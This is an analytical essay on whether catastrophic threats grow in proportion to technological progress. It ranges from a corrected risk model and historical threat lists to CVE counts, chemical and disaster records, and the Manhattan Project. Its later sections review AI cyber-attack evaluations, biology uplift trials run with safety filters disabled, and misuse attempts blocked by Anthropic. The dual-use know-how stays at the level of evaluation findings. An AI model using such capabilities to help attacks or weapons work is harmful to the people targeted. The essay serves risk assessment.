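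The correct method is to add up the agents present at each moment, as Sotos did in an appendix for a growing E. That gives (e^10 − 1)/0.5, or about 44,000 agent-years, and a probability of 36 percent. An equation in the draft does this correctly by multiplying together the chances of surviving each year. In a comment beside it, one of the two writers didn't see why it was necessary.

The growth rate is also wrong. Shovelain and Turchin describe the number of agents as doubling every two years, but e^(0.5t) doubles about every 17 months. With doubling every two years, the probability at year 20 is only about 3 percent, and it reaches 95 percent near year 33.

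| Year | Formula in the draft | Agents added up over time, same growth | Agents added up over time, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 24% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 99% | 36% | 3% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 15% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 61% |
| 35 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

Part of their conclusion still holds after the correction. While the number of agents keeps doubling, the cumulative risk, H, roughly doubles with it. The probability goes from 5 to 95 percent when H rises about 60-fold, which takes about six doublings, or 12 years if each takes two years. The starting values hardly affect this. If each agent were ten times less dangerous, the same steep rise would come less than seven years later. A society watching the annual risk from the early years would see almost no danger until shortly before the risk became very high.

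All of this requires the number of agents to keep doubling until there are about 100,000. Access to nuclear weapons has grown much more slowly, from one state in 1945 to nine some 80 years later, or about one doubling every 25 years. Software and biological equipment are easier to copy than uranium plants, so access to them may well spread faster. But computers improved greatly over those 80 years without making nuclear weapons cheap, so general progress doesn't guarantee exponential growth in access to every dangerous technology. Shovelain and Turchin also suggest that a smaller catastrophe might end the doubling by stopping technological growth before a larger one became possible.

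### More dangerous technology and more kinds of it

In the next step of the draft, the technology itself becomes more dangerous, so p grows too. In the example, p starts at about 1 in 6,000 and grows as an exponential of an exponential. The probability of catastrophe is 2 percent after two years and nearly 100 percent before the end of the third. But shortly before year three, the formula puts p itself above 100 percent, which is impossible. The sudden jump comes almost entirely from assuming that every agent becomes thousands of times more dangerous in three years.

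Shovelain and Turchin justify this growth by assuming that the number of researchers grows exponentially and that each makes a constant amount of progress a year. The history of computer chips doesn't support the second assumption, because research productivity there fell steeply.

Only the last step concerns the proportionality assumption. Shovelain and Turchin expect the number of types of catastrophic risk to grow exponentially too. They note that the first plausible idea of a technological catastrophe dates from the start of the nuclear age, and that people now know of about ten main types. However, the list may have grown partly because more people started looking for risks. Most of the entries are hypothetical, so they don't show how often real threats arrive.

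The draft asserts that progress brings new kinds of threat at an exponential rate but doesn't model this. It has four question marks where the equation for a growing number of kinds should be. It also leaves open whether to add the probabilities of different risks together. They shouldn't be added, because two independent risks of 60 percent each would total 120 percent, when the true chance of at least one catastrophe is 84 percent.

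Letting the number of types grow would not change the result much. If the number doubles every 20 years, and each new type is immediately available to as many agents as the old ones, the probability reaches 95 percent in about year 31 instead of about year 33. Nearly all the danger in this model comes from more people getting access to each technology, rather than from drawing new balls out of the urn.

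### What AI researchers expect

Some people who build AI systems expect faster AI research to make many other dangers worse. Field interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 18 described it as a "meta risk" that amplifies all the others. One participant said, "It just speeds up other threat models." Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

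The sample can't show how common these views are among AI researchers, and Field and colleagues don't claim that researchers agree. They invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found ten of the participants through professional contacts and recommendations, and most of the others through papers or workshops on self-improving AI and related subjects, so people with a strong interest in the question were more likely to be included. Even if the 25 had been chosen at random, the true share of researchers who hold the "meta risk" view could be anywhere from about half to almost nine in ten. Only one person decided which themes each interview contained.

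Interviews are better at revealing people's reasons, and the participants' reasons differed more than the totals suggest. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but participants in 16 interviews raised doubts about explosive growth, for example because computing power or data might run short. A researcher can believe that automated AI research would make every other risk worse and still doubt that it will make progress explosive.

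The participants also had little reason to distinguish new threats from old ones. An AI system that helped more people make a known virus would speed up an existing threat without adding a new one. Nobody asked the participants whether doubling the speed of progress would bring twice as many new threats. The 18 interviews are therefore better evidence that they worried about access and speed in general than that they believed new threats arrive in fixed proportion to progress.

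## What does the historical record of new threats show?

A researcher could test the proportionality assumption directly by dating every threat-creating technology and comparing the dates with a measure of overall progress, but nobody appears to have published such a test. The researcher would have to define a threat before starting to count, date each technology from when it became possible rather than from when people began to worry about it, and measure progress independently of the list of threats. History also offers too few cases, because a comparison of two equally long periods would need about 70 threats in total to have an 80 percent chance of telling a doubled rate from an unchanged one.

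The number of US patent secrecy orders looks like a possible substitute. Under a 1951 law, the government can issue a secrecy order on any patent application whose publication it thinks would harm national security. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports 45 new orders in the 2020 fiscal year and 356 in 2024. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts the number of applications at about 600,000 a year, so the share placed under new orders rose from about one in 13,000 to one in 1,700.

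Officials seem to have changed what they chose to hide, since the Navy, the Air Force and a Pentagon office that controls technology exports accounted for 290 of the 311 extra orders. Inventions surely didn't become eight times as dangerous in four years. The number of orders had also been much higher before 2020. The Federation of American Scientists reported 143 for 2011, and 132 in figures it published in 2017. Many orders only restrict exports of useful military equipment, which may create no new kind of harm.

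### A short list of global threats

The table is a minimal list of technologies that could plausibly kill people on a global scale. Other people would choose differently.

| Technology | First possible | Early warning of mass harm |
|---|---|---|
| CFC refrigerants, which destroy the ozone layer | 1928 | 1974 |
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1939 |
| Thermonuclear bomb | 1952 | 1949 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1973 or 2011 | 1974 |
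| Mirror bacteria | Not yet | 2024 |

Engineered pathogens can be dated to 1973, when biologists first put foreign genes into a bacterium, or to 2011, when two laboratories reported making a deadly bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Nobody can make them yet, but 38 scientists warned in 2024 that immune systems might fail to recognise them.

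With the earlier date for pathogens, four technologies on the list arrived between 1928 and 1973, and none has arrived since. The US patent office granted about 2.4 million patents from 1925 to 1975 and about 8.6 million from 1976 to 2025. If threats were a fixed share of patented inventions, each threat would have about a 22 percent chance of falling in the first period. The chance that all four would do so is 0.22^4, or about 0.2 percent.

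At face value, that is strong evidence against the proportionality assumption. But the date for engineered pathogens is disputed, and if it is 2011, the chance of a result at least as lopsided rises to 3.5 percent. If two threats from the last 50 years have also gone unrecognised, the chance rises to 12 percent, which is no longer remarkable.

The definition of a new threat matters just as much. Treating the thermonuclear bomb as an improved fission bomb removes an entry from the list, and including coal-burning engines, because of climate change, adds one from the eighteenth century. Including dangers that don't exist yet, such as mirror bacteria or Joy's molecular assemblers, adds several entries at the end and makes new threats appear to arrive at an accelerating rate.

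Measuring the power of weapons gives another trend. *The Search for signals of technological activities in the galaxy* (2010) uses a lethality index, which estimates the most people a weapon could kill in an hour of use. The index rose 60-million-fold in 100 years, or about 20 percent a year on average. Counting each tenfold increase as a new threat gives nearly eight in the century. But the Soviet Union tested the most powerful bomb in history in 1961, and later warheads were mostly less powerful, so we can't assume this growth will continue.

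### When a threat exists before anyone notices

CFCs had been in use for more than 40 years before Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that they could destroy ozone. Chemists at General Motors developed CFCs 24 years before the first thermonuclear bomb test, but a list ordered by first warning puts CFCs after the bomb. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of existential risk* mixes dates of development with dates of first concern. It lists the first nuclear explosion alongside the period when chemical and biological weapons became a concern.

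If threats are dated by when people recognized them, they can seem to arrive faster over time even when they are created at a steady rate. Suppose inventors create one threat every ten years from 1900 to 2000, but nobody looks for threats until 1970, and researchers then find one every three years. A list of their discoveries would have no entries for the first 70 years and ten in the next 30.

Ord similarly distinguishes risks that people have raised or lowered from risks that they discovered had always been higher or lower than they had thought. Nuclear winter is an example of the second kind. In the early 1980s, scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. The arsenals that could cause this had already existed for about 20 years.

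### More software flaws, or more searching?

Records of software flaws, chemicals and accidents have many more entries than any list of global threats. Researchers can use them to compare the number of dangers each year with the number per unit of new technology and with the harm done, but the entries are not new kinds of catastrophe.

Security researchers give each publicly reported software flaw a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number. The yearly totals below come from the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026).

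| Year | CVE records published |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,287 |
| 2021 | 19,862 |
| 2022 | 24,647 |
| 2023 | 28,312 |
| 2024 | 39,718 |
| 2025 | 47,801 |
| 2026, to 21 November | 100,928 |

The total grew by about 27 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and then more than doubled. In February 2026 the security organisation FIRST forecast about 59,000 CVEs (publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities) for the year, with a 90 percent interval of 30,000 to 118,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026), which used data to the end of April, raised the figure to only 65,632.

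The main reason for the jump was probably better searching. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the flaws to AI-aided searches. This is hard to check because CVE records have no standard label for flaws that AI found. VulnCheck credited Anthropic, whose AI models attracted much of the attention, with only 442 CVEs by 9 November.

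Many of the flaws are also older than their CVE numbers. Gamblin reports that an Anthropic model found 271 old bugs that Mozilla then fixed in one version of its Firefox browser. Publishing these bugs added no new flaws, and users were safer once they installed the fix.

Rule changes have also raised the count. The Linux project began assigning its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and gave them to thousands of bug fixes. More organisations can now issue the numbers. This is one reason Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks attacks on software, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published.

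There is no good measure of how much software exists. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, reported about 60 million new repositories, or code projects, in 2020 and 121 million in 2025. The number of CVEs per million new projects therefore rose from about 240 to 395. The comparison is crude because a repository may hold a student's homework or a program that runs a power station, and many of the flaws are in older code. If it is roughly right, published flaws grew faster than software even before the jump in 2026.

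Counts of the software flaws that attackers have used show different trends. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, listed 245 in 2025 and 283 in 2026 up to early November, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). As a proportion of all flaws published, however, CISA's count fell from about 5.4 to 3.4 per thousand, based on NDTV's totals. Google counted 127 in all of 2025 and 141 from January to August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.

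VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its broader list in 2026 and considers the share of flaws that are exploited stable at about 1.4 percent, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). A stable share would mean that attackers were using about twice as many flaws as a year earlier. Every count shows an increase in exploitation, but CISA and Google both found that it grew more slowly than the number of published flaws. The totals for 2026 may still rise, because evidence of an attack often takes months to appear.

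Even the number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of harm, because attackers may use a flaw only once or many times. In 2023 criminals used a single flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from more than 2,500 organisations.

The CVE count also doesn't measure new kinds of threat. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that more than 8,000 of the flaws published in 2025 allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit. Programmers have known about this type of flaw for decades. The standard catalogue of weakness types has fewer than a thousand entries, and thousands of new flaws may fall under a single entry.

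### Hundreds of thousands of chemicals

A chemical can also be dangerous long before anyone tests it properly. In *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* (2022), Linn Persson and colleagues estimated that about 350,000 chemicals and mixtures were on the world market. They argued that companies were producing and releasing new substances faster than governments could assess and monitor them. Chemical production had grown about 50-fold since 1950.

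Europe has some of the strictest chemical laws, but Persson and colleagues reported that about 80 percent of the substances registered under its main law had been in use for at least ten years without a safety assessment. An earlier review by the European Environment Agency estimated that scientists had thoroughly characterised the hazards of only about 500 of the roughly 100,000 chemicals on the European market.

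*Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the safe limit for releasing inadequately tested synthetic chemicals is zero. The world far exceeds that limit. But an untested chemical isn't necessarily harmful, so the number of untested chemicals measures how much we don't know rather than how many threats exist.

The Stockholm Convention's list of banned or restricted chemicals is closer to a count of threats. The treaty covers pollutants that persist in the environment and build up in living things. Its list began with 12 substances or groups of substances in 2001 and now has more than 30. Governments have added almost one a year, but companies were already selling most of the later additions before 1980, so the rate of additions doesn't show how fast new dangers appeared. The later additions include lindane, an insecticide from the 1940s,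 and PFOS, which manufacturers began using in stain-proof fabrics in the 1950s.

Chemistry progressed much more steadily. *Exploration of the chemical space and its three historical regimes* (Llanos et al., 2019) found that the number of new compounds chemists reported each year grew by about 4.4 percent annually from 1800 to 2015. At that rate, only about a fifth of the compounds known in 2015 were known by 1980. If persistent pollutants were a fixed share of compounds, most of those on the Stockholm list should have been first reported after 1980.

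This comparison probably exaggerates how far the number of known dangers has lagged behind the number of new compounds, because most new compounds never leave the laboratory and scientists have had less time to find the dangers of recent ones. The lag may also reflect real improvement. Since the 1970s, companies in many countries have had to give regulators some information about a new chemical before selling it, and they may drop one that looks persistent or toxic.

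The World Health Organization estimated that a limited group of chemicals caused about 2 million deaths in 2019, nearly half of them from lead. People have used lead since antiquity, so the harm that chemicals do in any year depends heavily on old materials. The harm can also fall while the number of chemicals rises. After governments agreed to phase out CFCs and similar gases, the ozone layer began to recover. According to a 2023 United Nations assessment, it should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040.

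### Fewer disasters, except when one is enormous

Deaths from industrial and transport disasters are easier to count than deaths from chemicals. EM-DAT, a disaster database kept by the Belgian research centre CRED, includes an accident if, for example, it kills at least ten people or affects at least 100. CRED's *Technological Disasters* (2022) reports 5,390 such disasters and 166,068 deaths between 2000 and 2021. On a straight-line trend, disasters fell by about 12 a year and deaths by about 357 a year.

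The same trend implies that annual disasters fell from about 370 in 2000 to 120 in 2021, and deaths from about 11,300 to 3,800. The average disaster killed about 30 people in both years. World output grew by roughly 80 percent over the period, so disasters per unit of output fell by about four-fifths.

Better reporting raises the recorded counts, so it can't explain a decline. EM-DAT's coverage improved before 2000 and yearly counts then levelled off, according to *Geo-Disasters* (2025). Our World in Data (2025) warns that the database probably undercounts events before 2000. A graph that starts in 2000 should therefore be more reliable than one that starts in 1970, which could show a false rise. CRED suspects that the pandemic or gaps in reporting caused part of the sharp drop in transport accidents in 2020.

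The database also leaves out most of the harm from transport. Transport accounted for 69 percent of the disasters, but a car crash that kills two people is too small to be included. The World Health Organization estimated that 1.35 million people died on the roads in 2016, about 180 times the average yearly deaths from all disasters in the database. Its later estimate for 2021 was 1.19 million, about 5 percent lower than in 2010. The number of vehicles had more than doubled over that period, so deaths per vehicle fell by more than half.

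Older records show that a single event can reverse the trend in harm. Resources for the Future's *Recent trends in major natural disasters and industrial accidents* counted 293 accidents between 1945 and 1986 in which hazardous materials killed at least five people. The number of accidents per year peaked in 1979 and then fell steeply, yet deaths rose. A fuel truck crash in Afghanistan's Salang Tunnel killed 2,700 people in 1982, and a chemical leak at Bhopal, India, killed 3,849 in 1984. Those two accidents caused about 44 percent of the deaths in the record.

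Part of the earlier rise in accidents may be due to growth in industry, but Resources for the Future had no good worldwide measure of industrial activity to check this. Kletz (1994), in *Are Disasters Really Getting Worse?*, compared accidents with the size of the chemical industry. The industry doubled in the 1970s while the number of accidents that killed at least five people stayed the same, so the risk per unit of production roughly halved. In the 1980s the number of these accidents again stayed the same, but more people died.

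Man-made disasters now account for a small share of the financial losses from all disasters. The reinsurance company Swiss Re (2026) estimated that they cost $15 billion in 2025, out of $235 billion for all disasters. Man-made disasters cost an average of $13 billion a year over the previous ten years.

For ordinary technology, then, more production has not meant proportionally more disasters, but this is only modest reassurance about global threats. Engineers learn from ordinary accidents because they happen often and the survivors can change the design, which may not be true of a global catastrophe. Two events also dominate four decades of industrial deaths, so a long quiet period is little evidence of how bad the worst accident could be.

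### From discovery to bomb in six and a half years

Lists and counts leave out the steps between a discovery and a weapon. For the fission bomb, those steps took from December 1938 to July 1945, and historians know them in detail.

In Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split, releasing a large amount of energy. By the spring of 1939, physicists in Paris and New York had found that each split also released two or three neutrons, which might split other nuclei. If each split causes two more, 80 doublings split about half a kilogram of uranium, which takes less than a millionth of a second in a bomb.

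General progress in physics had brought the field to this point. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932, and laboratories in several countries had the equipment to repeat the Berlin experiment within weeks. Physicists published most of these early results, so Germany, Britain, France, the Soviet Union, Japan and the United States all started with much the same knowledge.

The obstacle to building a bomb was obtaining the material. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The rest is almost entirely uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically and is only about 1 percent heavier, so the two are extremely difficult to separate. Niels Bohr thought at first that making a bomb would require turning a whole country into a factory.

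In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that an atomic bomb might be possible. The government's first grant for uranium research was $6,000. In Britain in March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, rather than the tons others had expected. Their figure was tens of times too low, but it made a bomb look practical. Even so, by November 1941 the United States had approved only about $300,000 for all its uranium projects.

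After entering the war, the United States spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb. Around four-fifths went to two industrial sites, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. The Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the bombs, received about 4 percent. Nobody knew which method of separating uranium isotopes would work, so the army built plants for three at once. When copper ran short for the electromagnets in one plant, the army borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead.

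Engineers built reactors at Hanford to make plutonium, which chemists had first identified only in early 1941. In the summer of 1944, physicists at Los Alamos found that the reactors' plutonium would go off too early in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned. They switched to a much harder design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Less than a month later, the United States had destroyed Hiroshima with a uranium bomb and Nagasaki with a plutonium one.

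Unlike general progress, wartime money therefore paid for factories that no company would have built for profit and let people try several uncertain methods at once. About half of the six and a half years passed before the government decided to build a bomb at full scale.

Other countries took much longer with the same physics. Germany began research in 1939 but decided against an industrial programme in 1942 and never built a working reactor. The Soviet Union began its all-out effort in August 1945 and tested a bomb four years later, with the help of stolen American designs. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952. If research everywhere had gone twice as fast, fission might have been discovered sooner, but the date of the bomb would still have depended on when a government chose to pay for it.

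Not every weapon needs such a programme. In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for better insecticides when he made tabun, the first nerve agent. A tiny amount made him and his assistant ill. To produce tabun in quantity, the army needed a large plant, which began work in 1942, but the weapon itself came from ordinary commercial research. Faster research would bring discoveries like Schrader's sooner, even if no government was looking for them.

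## Are dangerous AI capabilities growing as fast as AI itself?

AI is the only technology for which researchers measure both general progress and dangerous capabilities several times a year. These measurements allow a direct test of proportionality, for which the list of historical threats is too short. If danger kept pace with progress, AI systems would get better at breaking into computers or helping to make a weapon about as quickly as they got better at everything else. This claim is narrower than the proportionality assumption, which concerns new kinds of threat.

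### How fast general ability is rising

No single test can track AI progress for long, because models fail almost every question when a hard test is new and answer almost all of them correctly a few years later. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines several dozen tests. Epoch's researchers estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so they can compare models that took different tests. They set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

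Epoch AI found that the best score has risen in nearly a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in many steps before answering. One of them, o1-mini, scored 136.6, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 held the record at 162.5. Models without this kind of reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year.

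On this measure, general progress sped up once and has kept a constant pace since. Epoch AI compared the index with other measures, including METR's tests of software work, and found a similar speedup in some of them. Individual scores are much less certain than the trend. The 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5's score runs from about 159 to 166, a range equal to nearly half a year of progress.

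### Longer and longer cyber-attack tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber capability by the length of the tasks a model can finish alone. In each task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system, and the task's length is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which a model should succeed 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

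In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted.

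The drop from 8 to 4.7 months doesn't prove that progress accelerated between November and February. Each figure comes from a curve fitted to a small number of models, and the earlier curve used fewer. But the later estimate is fairly robust, because leaving out any one model still gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The test is now almost too easy to measure the newest models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, even though AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length for them. AISI thinks it is too early to know whether the two models belong to a new, faster trend.

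### Comparing the two speeds

The size of an ECI point is arbitrary, so dividing the growth in task length by the growth in the ECI would not show which is faster. If Epoch had given GPT-5 a score of 170 instead of 150, the index would be rising by 28 points a year for the same progress in AI. Task length has a natural unit, but a model that can complete attacks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

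A fairer comparison uses the same unit for both. METR measures the length of general software tasks that AI can complete, and AISI calculated from METR's results that this length, at 80 percent success, has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. That is slightly faster than the 4.7 months for cyber tasks, but within that estimate's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months. So until early 2026, cyber capability grew about as fast as general software ability. This isn't surprising, because breaking into a computer is largely a software task.

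Another approach is to check whether a model that is far above the trend in cyber tests is also above the trend in general ability. GPT-5.5 was far above the cyber trend, but its general ability was ordinary for its date. When OpenAI released it in April 2026, it scored 158.7 on the ECI, about 1.5 points below Epoch's trend line. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses more computing power to answer, scored about 1.6 points above the line. Both gaps amount to about six weeks of progress and are well within the margin of error. The contrast suggests that cyber capability has recently moved ahead of general capability, but the evidence is from one model, on a test that is almost too easy for it.

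### Holding back one skill

Developers also influence how dangerous a model is by choosing what to train it on. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored less than a point below Claude Fable 5 on the ECI. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5, with fewer restrictions. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Opus 5 couldn't combine many software flaws into one attack, as Mythos 5 could. This was partly because Anthropic had deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and he suspected that its smaller size mattered too.

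Two models with almost the same general ability can therefore differ considerably in how well they attack computers, so danger doesn't have to grow in proportion to general progress. But the Opus line closed this gap within two months of the release of Opus 5. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber tests it covered. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new Opus matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every one. Mowshowitz had expected this, writing that avoiding cyber training would not work for long.

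### What novices achieved in a laboratory

In biology, the gap between test scores and practical results is much wider. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). That summer, a trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience tested whether such a model would let a beginner do the work.

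*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group could use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other had only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training, but nobody taught them laboratory methods or told them which materials to use. They had to complete separate tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus.

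The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with it and 55 percent without. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have more than doubled the chance of success, or reduced it by about a quarter. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't complete it.

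The trial was too small to settle the question because the work was much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with good records. The respondents' predictions of 12 and 27 percent were also far too high. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore much better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

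### Why high scores didn't help more

AI helps beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of problems. The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22 percent, novices with AI scored 28 percent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* in the Hindustan Times.

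The studies behind the figures of 4.16 and 1.4 measured different kinds of work, so the figures don't show that AI helps about three times as much at a computer as in a laboratory. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) caution against comparing such figures directly, but still conclude that AI has mostly helped with digital tasks and that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier.

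A common explanation is tacit knowledge, such as recognizing healthy cells by eye, which is easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice also played a part. The study examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA assembly task, which began with choosing the right pieces of DNA, a step that requires no manual skill.

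The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them, or 21 percent, completed the task. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method. Of those, 12 succeeded and 17 failed, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 percent. That rate might overstate how well the others would have done had they chosen correctly, since people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench.

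Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. A new trial might therefore show a larger effect, but nobody appears to have published a randomized laboratory trial with 2026 models. The best ECI score has risen by about 15 points since the trial began, which is roughly a year's progress. With only one trial, we can estimate how much AI helped novices in mid-2025 but not how fast that help is growing, so proportionality is harder to test in laboratory biology than in any other domain.

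Some other evidence suggests that the barrier is lower than the trial implies. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. AISI also said that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI. Such a success doesn't show that AI was necessary, though, because a few people in the 2025 trial succeeded with only the internet.

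Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, from their own laboratory experience, that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. Robots could also do some of the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA.

Better tests may narrow the gap between scores and laboratory results. Many existing tests use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, which are clearer than most of what people see in the lab. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. These tasks still test whether a model can interpret an experiment, rather than whether a beginner can carry one out.

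### Danger levels that companies set themselves

AI companies also decide for themselves whether their models have reached certain levels of danger. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which would widen access to an existing threat. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

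In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Later that month it gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same rating. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on many tests of general ability, but it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Opus 5.5 had also done well at cyber-attack, but Anthropic found no sign that it could develop new offensive capabilities. By Anthropic's account, then, the ability to create new threats was lagging behind general ability.

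These judgments are weaker evidence than a trial, because a company has a commercial interest in the outcome and its decisions partly reflect caution. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons, which is different from having measured that effect. A yes-or-no decision is also weak evidence of how fast capabilities are growing, since a model could improve steadily for a year without reaching CB-2 and then reach it with one small gain.

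Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's view on new biological weapons. Chan and colleagues found no published case of researchers making and testing a new human pathogen designed by AI. But such work could be secret, and AI has already designed complete viruses that infect only bacteria, 16 of which worked in the laboratory.

### From a test to an attack

In tests, AI's cyber capability has kept up with its general ability and may now be ahead of it. Its capability in hands-on biology was far behind its test scores in mid-2025, and nobody has measured it well since. How much harm follows also depends on who can use the models, what they want to do and how well their targets are protected.

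AISI's most realistic cyber tests use simulated company networks. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of them in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. But the networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started with access. AISI says its results don't show how models would perform against real, defended systems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in published software flaws after Claude Mythos appeared, but the counts from CISA and Google show that attackers' use of flaws has grown more slowly.

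For biology, the people in the trial may not be the ones who matter most. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). In one case, someone asked for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more harmful. The research was to take place at a military institute. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* notes that the research could also have led to better vaccines.

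Nobody reported that a weapon resulted, so this is evidence of attempted use rather than harm. It does suggest a risk the trial didn't measure, because a trained scientist already has the hands-on skills the novices lacked and can recognize more of a model's mistakes. Chan and colleagues expect AI to add proportionally less to what well-equipped groups can already do, but even a modest improvement in those groups' abilities could matter more.

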